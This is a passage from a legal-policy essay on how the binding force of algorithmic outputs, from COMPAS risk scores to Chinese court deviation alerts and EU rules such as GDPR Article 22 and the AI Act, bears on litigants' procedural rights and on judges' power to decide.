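These conditions are hard to reconcile with what happened in the case. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, which looks like using them to decide whether to imprison Loomis. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the higher court accepted this, although nobody can test such a statement. A binding score would have been easier to challenge in this respect, because Loomis could have shown what sentence a corrected score would have required.

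### Access to a system's workings

The right to see how a score works is closely tied to the right to an accurate sentence. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) reviews what due process requires of the information a sentencing judge uses. Since *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), the Supreme Court has held that a judge may not base a sentence on materially false information. *Beckles* confirmed that this protection still applies under advisory guidelines. The protection depends on the judge having relied on the information, even if no rule required the judge to follow it.

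Other safeguards are weaker at sentencing than at trial. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court let a judge consider 30 burglaries that the defendant had allegedly committed but had not been convicted of. The rules of evidence mostly do not apply to sentencing in federal court or in Wisconsin, although they do in Texas. Where they do not apply, a defendant may be unable to challenge a risk tool's reliability directly. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), a defendant argued that the risk scores did not meet Indiana's standard for expert evidence, but the state's Supreme Court held that the standard did not apply at sentencing.

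Villasenor and Foggo also explain why it is hard to show that a risk score is false. If a tool labels 100 people high risk and only five of them reoffend over many years, the label was clearly inaccurate for that group. But no one can see this from a single defendant's case, especially before knowing what the defendant will do. Loomis could correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire, but he could not tell whether the formula gave that answer too much weight. Without access to the method and its results for other people, the right to an accurate sentence covers very little beyond mistakes in the inputs.

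Like Landau and colleagues, Villasenor and Foggo call for consistent results and a saved copy of the exact version of the system that produced each score. They also want the input data saved. The saved copy is particularly important for a system that keeps learning after a court starts using it, because the version that scored the defendant may no longer exist a few weeks later. Villasenor and Foggo would also stop companies from using trade secret law to block access, although a court could issue a protective order limiting who sees the material and how they use it.

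A protective order addresses the company's best argument for secrecy, because it lets a defense expert examine a formula without publishing it. But a defendant facing a short sentence probably cannot afford a statistician, so a court system would do better to pay for one independent examination and give every defendant the results.

### Care budgets in Idaho and teachers' jobs in Houston

Two federal trial courts demanded more openness when algorithms had a more direct effect. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) concerned an Idaho program that pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions. The state used a formula to turn an assessment of each person's needs into an annual budget, and the person's care plan had to fit within that budget unless the state agreed to an increase. When some people's budgets fell sharply and they asked why, the state at first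 called the formula a trade secret.

Judge Winmill held that the formula arbitrarily deprived participants of benefits and so violated due process. The state had built it from badly flawed data and did not explain the results well enough for participants to challenge them. The court ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly, and improve its explanations and appeal process. These orders went further than giving each person a chance to object, since a fair hearing about one person's budget would not correct the others if the formula itself was wrong.

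The second case involved teachers in Houston, where the school district used software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results. A low score could lead the district to end a teacher's contract. The company kept the source code secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a score. Known errors were hard to correct because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

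In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claim before trial. He reasoned that they had no meaningful way to check their scores and could lose their jobs by mistake. He did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if an agency makes important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district later settled and agreed not to end teachers' contracts based on scores the teachers could not verify.

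That remedy would also have worked in Loomis's case. A court can require the state to choose between using a score and keeping it secret, without deciding whether the company has a right to secrecy.

The three cases are consistent with the view that outputs with more force require more procedure, but other differences between the cases could also explain why the teachers and the Idaho participants did better than Loomis. The Idaho court had detailed evidence that the formula was defective, while Loomis could offer only general doubts about COMPAS. Sentencing judges have traditionally had wide freedom to choose what information they use. The Houston ruling let a claim go to trial without deciding it, and the Houston and Idaho decisions came from trial courts, so they do not bind other courts.

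### Does less force mean less process?

The argument for giving people fewer rights against advisory outputs has three steps:

1. Procedural rights protect people against decisions that take away their liberty or property.
2. A binding output is such a decision, or a large part of one. An advisory output is only information for the judge who makes the decision.
3. The state therefore owes less procedure for the output itself when it is advisory, as long as the judge's own hearing is fair.

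The decisions on juries, notice and vagueness support this argument, and *Loomis* applies it to software. *Peugh* shows that the argument's second step is too simple. An output can make a harsher sentence much more likely without giving the judge any new power or duty. If a right protects against that likelihood, the output's advisory status does not defeat a claim under it. Each right therefore needs its own test, based on the output's legal force if the right limits the judge's power and on its practical force if the right protects against being harmed by the output.

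Access to a system's workings is one of the rights that depend on how an output affects decisions in practice. A defendant wants to examine COMPAS because an inaccurate score may lead to a longer sentence, and that can happen whether or not the law requires the judge to follow the score. The factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge* support the same conclusion, since one of them considers the risk that the state will wrongly deprive someone of an interest and whether additional procedures would reduce that risk.

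Suppose software wrongly labels 100 defendants as high risk, and independent testing would catch half of the errors. If the label determines the sentence, all 100 people serve too long, and testing would prevent this for 50 of them. If judges can ignore the label and it changes the sentence for only 30 of the 100, testing would help about 15. Making the label advisory therefore reduces the benefit of testing by 70 percent. That could justify a less expensive safeguard, but it does not justify having none, particularly when one round of testing would serve every later defendant.

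The court in *Loomis* did not examine how much risk scores influence judges. Research suggests that the influence is often modest, which supports Wisconsin's position. But it varies with the tool and the court, so the state should have to show that the influence is small before relying on that to limit a defendant's access.

The table shows how the cases apply to outputs with four degrees of force at sentencing. The entries for conclusive outputs are inferences, because none of the cases involved such an output.

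| Right at sentencing | Advisory | Comply-or-explain, like the guidelines since 2005 | Presumptively binding, like the guidelines before 2005 | Conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jury finds the facts that allow a harsher sentence | No | No (*Booker*) | Yes (*Blakely*, *Booker*) | Yes, for inputs that raise the sentence |
| Advance notice of a new ground for override | No | No special notice (*Irizarry*) | Yes, under Rule 32 (*Burns*) | No overrides to give notice of |
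| Challenge to a vague rule | No | No (*Beckles*) | Undecided, but the argument is strong | Probably yes |
| Protection from a harsher version adopted after the crime | Depends on how much it affects sentences | Yes (*Peugh*) | Yes | Yes |
| No reliance on materially false information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the system's workings | Not required in *Loomis* | Undecided | Stronger claim, by analogy with *K.W.* and Houston | Strongest claim |

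### Beyond criminal sentencing

None of the Supreme Court decisions in the table concerned software, so applying them to algorithms requires an argument by analogy. The analogy is closest for the jury right. In *Booker*, the government argued that the jury rule should not apply because a commission, not Congress, had written the guidelines. The Court found that this "lacks constitutional significance." The rule applied because the law required judges to follow the result, so it should also apply when a computer calculates that result. The analogy is weaker for retroactive changes, because an updated risk score may be new evidence rather than a new rule.

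Several of the rights are also confined to criminal cases. A bail hearing has no jury, so a state could make the PSA presumptively binding without submitting its nine inputs to a jury. The ban on ex post facto laws covers only punishment, and in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) the Supreme Court treated detaining dangerous defendants before trial as regulation, not punishment. New Jersey can therefore probably apply a stricter version of its framework to people accused of crimes committed before the change. *Burns* interpreted a rule of federal criminal procedure, so a right to similar notice in a benefits hearing would have to come from a statute or due process.

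The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many federal civil lawsuits for money. It does not apply in state courts, but state constitutions usually provide a similar right. A statute that made software's output conclusive on whether a driver was careless would take that question away from the jury. Making the output advisory might avoid this conflict with the jury right, but the lawyers would still need to be able to show the jury where the software went wrong.

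Due process applies much more widely. It protected the care budgets in Idaho and the teachers' contracts in Houston, and it applies to bail. The most useful claims for a defendant held because of a wrong score are therefore likely to be the rights to accurate information and to examine how the system produced the score.

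## Reasons owed to a superior: deviation alerts in Chinese courts

New Jersey judges who depart from a bail recommendation must explain why in an order that both sides can read and appeal. Some Chinese courts also make judges explain departures, but the explanation goes to the judge's superiors before the court issues its judgment. This still puts pressure on the judge, but the litigants get no explanation they can respond to.

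### The 2022 claim and its source

According to a widely repeated account from 2022, Chinese judges must consult an AI system in every case, and a judge who rejects its recommendation must explain why in writing. This would be a nationwide comply-or-explain rule. The account is based on an article by Xu Jianfeng, then director of the Supreme People's Court's information center. Chen covered the article for the South China Morning Post in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reporting that AI had "a role in every verdict."

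*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) mentions neither duty. It describes an engineering project to connect the computer systems of courts across China. The software indexes case files, recommends legal provisions and similar cases, helps to generate documents and checks them for errors. The article presents all of this as assistance, as does Xu's later book chapter, *Exemplifying Objective Information Theory* (2023). The systems are available on every judge's desktop, but judges aren't necessarily required to use them.

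The idea of a duty to consult more likely comes from an earlier Supreme People's Court policy on supervising judges. According to China Justice Observer, a trial version required judges to search for similar cases before ruling. In July 2020 the court issued separate guidance that made the search compulsory only in some cases, such as when there is no settled legal rule or a court leader asks for it. Even in those cases, judges have to look at past judgments but don't have to ask software how the case should end.

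The duty to explain has a firmer basis. CGTN (2022), a state broadcaster, described software that compares a draft judgment with similar cases and issues an "inconsistency warning," after which the judge must explain the difference. The 2022 account was therefore partly right, but judges owe this explanation when the software flags a particular draft, not every time they reject a recommendation.

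The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022), published in China Daily, reports that judges must always make the rulings under these opinions. But AI results may also serve as references in supervising judges, and the court told judges' managers and staff to make more use of technology that spots irregularities in how judges handle cases. The Chinese text, *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Judicial Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022), lists honest justice, better court management, and a lighter workload for judges among its goals.

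The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the limit in his report to the national legislature on March 9, 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This rules out a conclusive output, at least as official policy. It is compatible with deviation alerts, because a judge can be solely responsible for a ruling and still have to justify it to a superior first.

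### From a similar-case search to an alert

Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, draws on fieldwork and court documents to describe the main tools. Courts combine them differently, but the full sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The software searches a database of past judgments for cases that resemble the new one. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar.
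2. The judge reads the results and drafts a judgment.
3. The software compares the draft with the earlier rulings or with the court's administrative guidelines.
4. If the draft diverges, the software issues an alert. Some platforms also propose a correction.
5. The judge either changes the draft or justifies the difference to the court's leadership before going further.

In a hypothetical case, a worker sues for unpaid overtime and the judge drafts an award of 60,000 yuan. The software issues an alert because awards in similar cases were around 30,000. The judge thinks the higher figure is right because this employer falsified its time sheets. Under the procedure Luo describes, the judge has to give that reason to the court's leadership.

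Those leaders are the court's president and vice presidents and the heads of its divisions. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, traces their powers through court documents. A 2015 policy named four types of case that call for supervision, one of which is a case that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. A deviation alert can help leaders find such cases. Under national guidance from November 2021, a leader may then:

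- ask the judge for a report on the case;
- read the file or watch the hearing;
- ask the judge to reconsider the result;
- send the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee, the court's highest internal body;
- report the case to a higher court.

A leader who disagrees with the judge may not simply replace the ruling. Papagianneas explains that advice from a meeting of professional judges does not bind the judge and must go into the case file. But when the adjudication committee decides a case instead of advising on it, China's Organic Law of the People's Courts requires the trial judges to carry out its decision. The law also normally requires the judgment to disclose that decision and the reasons for it.

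Formally, a deviation alert creates a comply-or-explain rule, since judges are not limited to a fixed list of reasons for departing from earlier rulings. But the court leader who hears the explanation can repeatedly ask the judge to reconsider, or refer the case to a higher level. Like strict appellate review, this can make the earlier rulings presumptively binding, but people outside the court cannot see when it does.

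### Differences between courts and the missing override rate

Xu and colleagues explain that each Chinese court pays for its own smart court systems, which produces "separate construction, independent operation, and decentralized management." Papagianneas (2024) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, that the central authorities set broad principles and let local courts experiment, so practice can vary significantly from one city to the next.

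China Brief's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, a 2021 article also by Papagianneas, describes a platform built for supervision in Yibin, a city in Sichuan. Each court chooses which kinds of case the software flags to a higher court, where a person decides whether the case needs attention and can guide the lower court through the platform. If the judge skips a required step, the software can freeze the case until the court president allows it to continue. Jiangxi province built its "Judge e-Assistant" to relieve overworked judges. It suggests laws and similar cases and helps draft documents, but it also records every decision a judge makes during the case, and managers can use those records for supervision.

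Other courts seem to use the technology less than official accounts imply. In *Practical Difficulties in Building Smart Courts and Ways to Resolve Them*, Ye (2022) found that officials in one unnamed city promoted the systems forcefully but that actual use stayed limited. *From Experiential Rationality to Digital Rationality* (2024), by Xiao, Ji and Niu of a Shanghai district court, lists problems with the data and algorithms behind platforms that recommend similar cases. It proposes adding deviation warnings, which suggests that such warnings were far from universal in 2024.

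Practice may become more uniform as language models spread. The South China Morning Post reported in 2026 that Shenzhen's trial assistant covers 85 judicial procedures and will expand to dozens more cities. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three per working day. At that pace, having to write even a short explanation could discourage judges from departing from the system's suggestions. The newspaper gives no figures on how often judges reject them.

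Nobody seems to have published an override rate for any of these systems. Papagianneas studied how the courts intend supervision to work and expressly left out how judges use it. Luo reports that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and that judges in one Jiangsu court described AI drafting as "multiple-choice justice," but doesn't count cases. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), based on fieldwork in criminal cases, found that prosecutors struggle to depart from the system's suggested sentence once they have seen it. This is evidence that the system influences decisions in practice, but it concerns prosecutors rather than judges, and the study doesn't measure the size of the effect.

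The courts could calculate how often judges change a draft after an alert, because platforms like Yibin's log every step. They would need to count the alerts, the drafts that judges then changed and the drafts they issued unchanged. Those counts would still leave out the departures that judges never drafted because they expected an alert.

### The courts' case for supervision

Chinese courts have serious reasons for wanting supervision. One judge knows only a limited number of cases, as the *Report on the Informatization of Chinese Courts* (2017) points out, so judges in different regions can treat like cases differently without realizing it. A warning shows the judge the difference while there is still time to reconsider, and it doesn't depend on somebody bringing an appeal. The courts also face an enormous caseload. In its work report, the Supreme People's Court (2026) counted 37.5 million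 trial and enforcement cases before Chinese courts in 2025, nearly 11 percent more than the year before.

Recorded supervision also seems better than the system it replaced. Court leaders used to approve judgments in cases they had not heard, often after giving instructions orally. According to Papagianneas, this created many opportunities for corruption and made it hard to tell who was responsible for a ruling. Reforms from 2015 ended leaders' power to approve such judgments, made judges responsible for their cases for life and required a record of every intervention. Empirical research found that judges gained autonomy and opportunities for corruption shrank, partly because a record of interference could ruin a leader's career.

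Court leaders then became reluctant to supervise at all, in case someone accused them of interfering. They also worried that independent judges were making rulings less consistent. The courts responded by defining what leaders may do and using software to find cases for them to review. An alert that follows a fixed rule and leaves a record is better than a private phone call from the court president.

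However, the record is less reliable than the rules suggest. Papagianneas cites researchers who found that leaders in the courts they surveyed avoided registering their interventions. Leaders have so much influence over promotion that they can persuade a judge not to record an intervention. In 2021, the Supreme People's Court complained that some courts had neglected supervision while others had in effect brought back the old approval system.

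*The Operating System and Institutional Logic of Trial Management* (Fan, 2025) describes how supervision expanded again from 2023, as courts promoted advance review of judges' work by court leaders and new indicators for scoring trial quality. Fan accepts that there is a case for supervising judges who have recently gained power, but warns that supervision can deprive courtroom hearings of substance and substitute consistency with policy for coherent legal principle. He recommends adjusting supervision to the type of case, which seems sensible, since a warning about a routine debt claim is much less of a threat than one about a lawsuit against the government.

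### A published reason and an internal one

The overtime case shows how differently the two kinds of reason work. Assume that the alert and the judge's explanation stay inside the court.

| What the judge does | What the court's leaders can see | What the worker and employer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 60,000 yuan and explains | The alert, the draft and the explanation | A judgment for 60,000 |
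| Cuts the award to 30,000 after the alert | The alert and both drafts | A judgment for 30,000 |
| Drafts 30,000 from the start to avoid an alert | An ordinary case | A judgment for 30,000 |

The second row shows the most troubling case for a party who wants to contest the outcome. The worker has lost half of her award because of a comparison with cases she may never have seen. She can appeal, but the judgment will give reasons for the lower figure, and she cannot learn that the judge first thought she deserved more. Recording the alert in the file may not help her, because Chinese courts have long kept internal deliberations in a secondary file that parties and their lawyers cannot read.

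A lawyer who wants to argue that the comparison was unfair may also struggle to find the cases that the software used. China Judgments Online, the public database, held over 137 million decisions in November 2022. But Papagianneas reports in his thesis that the Supreme People's Court began publishing less in 2021, and that any search now shows only the first 600 results. The lawyer could be working from a much smaller collection than the court has.

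An appeal is even weaker if the higher court took part in the first decision. On a platform like Yibin's, the court that guides the judge through a flagged case may also hear the appeal, in which case the worker would be asking it to correct a result it had helped shape.

The effect on independence depends most on the power that the reader of the explanation has over the judge. An appeals court can reverse a ruling, but it does so openly and must give its own reasons. A division head can affect the judge's workload, evaluation and promotion without reversing anything. Lifelong responsibility gives judges some reason to resist, since they will answer for the ruling whoever suggested it. But it can also make them cautious, because a judge who departs from similar cases and turns out to be wrong has ignored a recorded warning. Zhang's statement that only judges bear responsibility may therefore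 make judges more likely to follow the alert, even though he meant it as a limit on AI.

The best argument for internal reasons is consistency. They cover cases that nobody appeals, and they take effect before a wrong judgment does any harm. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* reports that the system studied seems to make sentencing more consistent. But an alert measures only how far a draft judgment is from earlier rulings, which may themselves be wrong.

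The alerts can also strengthen a majority view without anyone producing a new argument for it. Suppose 70 of 100 earlier judgments hold that delivery riders are not employees, and judges in the next 100 cases would split the same way without alerts. If alerts persuade half of the 30 judges who would side with the riders to change their drafts, 85 of the new judgments will go against the riders. The database will then contain 155 such judgments out of 200, or 77.5 percent, and the next judge who sides with a rider will look more unusual. If those 30 judges had published their reasons instead, a higher court could have compared the two views and settled the question.

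A court could keep much of the benefit by sending the alert only to the judge and requiring the judge to explain any departure in the judgment. After cases close, court leaders could study the alerts to find questions on which judges disagree, and ask the Supreme People's Court for a public ruling on them. Leaders would lose the chance to stop an inconsistent judgment before it takes effect, but the losing party could still appeal, knowing the judge's actual reason for the departure.

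## Whether the human judge still decides

A Chinese judge who changes a draft after an alert still signs the judgment, and official policy there still treats the judge as the only decision-maker. The signature does not settle who made the decision. The most basic objection to binding outputs is that a judge who has to follow software is no longer judging, however accurate the software is. As an argument, it runs:

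1. Judicial power belongs to human judges.
2. A judge who must follow an output unless a sufficient reason appears has given that power up.
3. Presumptively binding outputs are therefore unlawful, or at least illegitimate.

The claim that judicial power belongs to humans is fairly safe in law. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a law firm's analysis, notes that South Africa's Constitution allows any suitably qualified "woman or man" to become a judicial officer and requires them to swear an oath. The US Constitution lets federal judges stay in office during "good Behaviour" and protects their pay, which would make little sense for a program. But these texts specify who may hold the office, not how much of each decision the judge must make alone, so the argument depends on the claim about giving power up.

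### Judges who already have to follow rules

One reply is that judges regularly follow rules they disagree with. A judge who thinks a mandatory minimum sentence is unjust must still impose it, and a trial judge must apply a precedent that seems wrong. They are still considered judges. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that Congress had delegated too much power to the federal Sentencing Commission and upset the separation of powers. The Commission's guidelines restricted every federal sentence at the time. The Court later ended the guidelines' binding force in *Booker* to protect the jury's role rather than the judge's.

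Defenders of the objection can answer that statutes, precedents and guidelines have human authors who are responsible for them. Voters can remove legislators, a sentencing commission can explain its ranges, and appeal judges sign their opinions. Nobody can hold a program accountable in these ways.

That answer is weak when applied to a tool like the Public Safety Assessment. In New Jersey, the courts and the legislature wrote the policy behind the tool's recommendations, so citizens would know whom to blame if the state made the recommendations presumptively binding. The arrangement would resemble the old sentencing guidelines, except that a computer would do the arithmetic.

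The answer is much stronger against a system that learns patterns from data. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, observed in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, that even well-informed people cannot predict what such a system will produce. Its developers choose the data and the training goal, but nobody writes the rule that decides a particular case. A legislature could adopt one fixed version of the system by statute and take responsibility for that choice and for the system's general record, but no legislator could explain why a particular tenant lost her deposit. When a statute has an effect that nobody foresaw, a judge can at least show how its wording produced that effect.

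Rules and outputs also differ in how much they leave to the judge. Given a rule that carpets last ten years, the judge knows how to value a carpet but still has to find out who ruined it. An output that the landlord should return $600 already settles both questions, so the judge only has to look for a sufficient reason to reject it.

How much power the judge loses depends on how much of the case the algorithm's output covers and on which reasons the law accepts for rejecting that output. If those reasons include wrong inputs, missing facts, a case unsuited to the algorithm, legal mistakes and mercy, the judge has to examine most of the case before following the output. The judge still can't reject it because of a disagreement with its policy or a different weighing of the same evidence. Judges never had much right to reject a result over policy, but being unable to act on their own weighing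 of the evidence is a real loss, since weighing evidence is a large part of what trial judges do.

Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that human judgment matters most in hard cases. Their paper identifies three kinds: cases with facts the law did not anticipate, cases where a vague standard does not settle whether the facts meet it, and cases where the competing interests have no common measure (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). They argue that software can decide a case only after somebody has chosen the values it should apply, and that in a hard case, choosing those values is the court's job. Using AI in such cases moves the political choice from the judge to the people who design and govern the system.

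A presumptively binding rule could handle new kinds of facts, because the judge could find that the case lies outside the system's design, but it would handle vague standards badly. Suppose a statute requires drivers to take "reasonable care," and the software finds that a driver who glanced at a map for two seconds met that standard. A judge who thinks two seconds was too long can point to no new fact or error, only a different view of what is reasonable. Alston and Lehr would leave the decisive judgment in hard cases to humans and let AI help in routine ones. That division is sensible, but the judge should decide which cases are hard, because software that sorted the cases would also control when a human got to decide.

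### Judges who give power away and legislatures that take it

The objection that a judge has "given up" power applies most clearly to a judge who signs whatever a chatbot writes, because nobody authorized the judge to hand over the decision. If a statute makes an output binding, the judge who follows it is obeying the law, and the objection is to what the legislature did.

Sales describes two English doctrines that deal with the first situation, although he was discussing government officials rather than judges. An official may not delegate a decision that Parliament assigned to that official, as happened when a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. An official with discretion also may not "fetter" it, which means following a policy so rigidly that individual circumstances no longer count. On his account, using an automated system could be lawful if the official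 meets three conditions:

- The official exercises meaningful oversight of the decision, rather than making a token gesture.
- The official has the authority and competence to change the result.
- The official has considered all the relevant data.

English law allows officials to apply a general policy consistently as long as they remain willing to listen to someone with an unusual case. Sales thinks courts should recognize that automated systems can help with consistency. An official who adopts an output as the normal answer but takes exceptions seriously may therefore be acting lawfully. The output can be presumptively binding under this approach if the official may depart from it for a broad range of reasons. An official who can depart from it only for reasons on a short, closed list would struggle to meet the condition about authority.

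These doctrines protect a discretion that Parliament has granted, so they offer little help if Parliament makes the output binding. A litigant would then need a constitutional right or some other higher law, such as the data protection regulation in the European Union.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case shows that this right may apply even when a human, such as a judge, signs the decision.

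A German woman, whom the court called OQ, could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, gave the lender negative information about her. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary by Nathan Genicot, gives her score as 85.96 percent. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because lenders chose whom to give loans.

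In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the judges ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU judges gave two main reasons:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that covers acts with a significant effect on someone, and the score had such an effect.
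2. A narrower reading would let companies avoid the law. The scoring company would owe no explanation because it did not decide, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination.

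A presumptively binding output probably meets the "draws strongly" test. In *SCHUFA*, the evidence that the score mattered was how often lenders refused people with low scores, although lenders might have refused some of them anyway. A presumptively binding output requires no such inference, because the law makes the output the ruling unless the judge finds a reason to reject it. The case for applying Article 22 weakens if the accepted reasons are so broad that judges regularly reject the output.

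An advisory output can also meet the test if judges follow it closely enough. Genicot notes that, awkwardly, the ruling can make the same score a decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does. Courts would have the same problem. Kentucky's judges followed the same bail recommendation to very different degrees, so its practical force varied by courtroom. Whether Article 22 applies depends mainly on that practical force, so a court administrator cannot tell from a system's legal label whether it is covered.

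The reasoning in the credit case, *SCHUFA*, may apply less strongly to a court that runs its own software. *SCHUFA* involved a scoring company and a separate lender, and part of the reasoning was that neither could give the applicant a full explanation. A court could be made to explain its own software, which would weaken the argument about avoiding the law, though the broad meaning of "decision" would still apply.

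### How Article 22 applies to courts

The GDPR covers courts, but Article 55 prevents data protection authorities from supervising them when they act judicially. A litigant who thinks software decided a civil case would therefore normally have to raise the point on appeal or before a special body within the judiciary. Article 23 also lets member states restrict the right against solely automated decisions to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. Criminal cases come under Directive 2016/680, whose Article 11 similarly forbids solely automated decisions that harm a person, unless a law authorizes them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

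None of this prohibits automated rulings outright. A member state could authorize them by statute, provided that a party could get a human to intervene. That is close to the rule under which an output binds unless a party asks for a judge, so European data protection law is more permissive of such a rule than one would expect from the delegation objection. The right to an independent and impartial tribunal, in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, might still require more than human intervention on request.

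It is less clear whether review by a judge with limited power to override the output counts as "human intervention." The party could express a view to the judge and contest the output, but the judge might have to follow it even if convinced that the evidence had been weighed badly. *SCHUFA* did not address how much power the human must have. The better reading is that the human must be able to change the result for any reason that bears on the individual case, because a right to contest a decision does little for the party if the person hearing the challenge cannot change it.

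EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change.

### The AI Act's oversight rule

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their intended use. Annex III of the regulation (European Union, 2024) lists as high-risk systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a set of facts. Guidance from the European Commission treats software that drafts decisions in small claims, for example, as high-risk without exception, because the draft is so close to the final decision. The Act has an exemption for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm lists classifying documents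 as one example. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidance is a draft from May 2026 and will not be binding even when final.

The software remains high-risk even if a judge reviews the draft. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the guidelines treat human involvement as a duty that comes with the classification, not a way to avoid it. This approach is sounder than asking how strongly the judge relied on the software, because a court can apply it before anyone has used the software.

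Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to give those people the necessary authority. The Act's introductory recitals add that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision.

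A national law that made such an output presumptively binding would be hard to reconcile with these provisions. Its defenders could argue that Article 14 concerns design, so it is enough that the judge can reject the draft on screen, even if national law restricts when the judge may do so. Critics could reply that a judge who needs an approved reason to reject the draft lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The critics have the stronger argument, because the judge has little power to override the draft if the law usually forbids it. A comply-or-explain rule would not raise this difficulty, because the judge could always reject the output.

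These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. The new date for the uses in Annex III is December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Systems already in use by then have longer to comply, but those intended for public authorities must do so by August 2, 2030, in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Until the duties apply, a litigant in an EU court has to rely mainly on data protection law, the right to a fair trial and national law.

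The Act may also leave out simple tools, because it covers only "AI systems" and a fixed table of points might not qualify. Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it uses AI. A clerk who looked up the same points in a printed table would probably fall outside both laws, even if the result bound the judge just as tightly. A legislature worried about judges losing power would do better to regulate how strongly the output binds the judge than the technology that produces it.

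### Italy reserves the decision

Italy's Law 132/2025 has been in force since October 2025. Whenever courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The Ministry of Justice may regulate AI for organizing court services and other administrative work.

The law's list is more useful than a general promise of human control because it covers the separate steps of a judgment. If a score bound the judge only on a defendant's risk, the judge would still choose the final order but would no longer assess all the facts. Requiring judges to explain why they depart from a score seems compatible with the law, since they remain free to depart from it.

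The following table compares Article 15 with Article 22 of the GDPR. The entries are inferences from the two texts and from *SCHUFA*.

| Force of the output | GDPR Article 22 | Italy's Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory or comply-or-explain | Applies only if judges rely on the output strongly in practice | Allowed |
| Presumptively binding | Probably applies, so a law must authorize it and provide safeguards | Not allowed |
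| Binding unless a party asks for a judge | Applies, but the right to a judge supplies one of the required safeguards | Not allowed |
| Conclusive | Applies, and the lack of human intervention makes it unlawful | Not allowed |

Italy's rule is stricter about legal force, but it does not obviously limit practical influence. A judge who signs every draft without reading it has still formally made each decision that the law reserves to judges. Article 22 could apply to that judge, at least in theory. The Italian rule is also an ordinary statute that a later parliament could amend, although the Constitution separately makes judges subject only to the law.

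### Suing a judge for using AI

In August 2026, a US federal court considered a lawsuit by T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer involved in a Nevada family case, against the state judge, Mari Parlade. He claimed that she had relied "wholly" on AI, without any human thought, so her ruling was not a judicial act. If the ruling was not a judicial act, she would lose the immunity that normally protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions.

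Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*. Judges are immune even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority, unless the act was not judicial in nature or they clearly had no jurisdiction. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider factors such as whether judges normally perform it and whether it concerned a case before that judge. Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily qualifies. Phillips cited no authority for his claim that using AI had removed the jurisdiction of the judge he sued.

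The decision establishes very little about whether judges may delegate to AI. The court assumed the accusation was true, as courts generally do at this stage, and held that Phillips could not sue over it. As Eugene Volokh noted in Reason, a litigant can still raise the objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. Immunity protects judges from personal lawsuits so that they can decide without fear, even when their rulings are plainly wrong. A ruling can therefore be a "judicial act" for immunity purposes and still be invalid.

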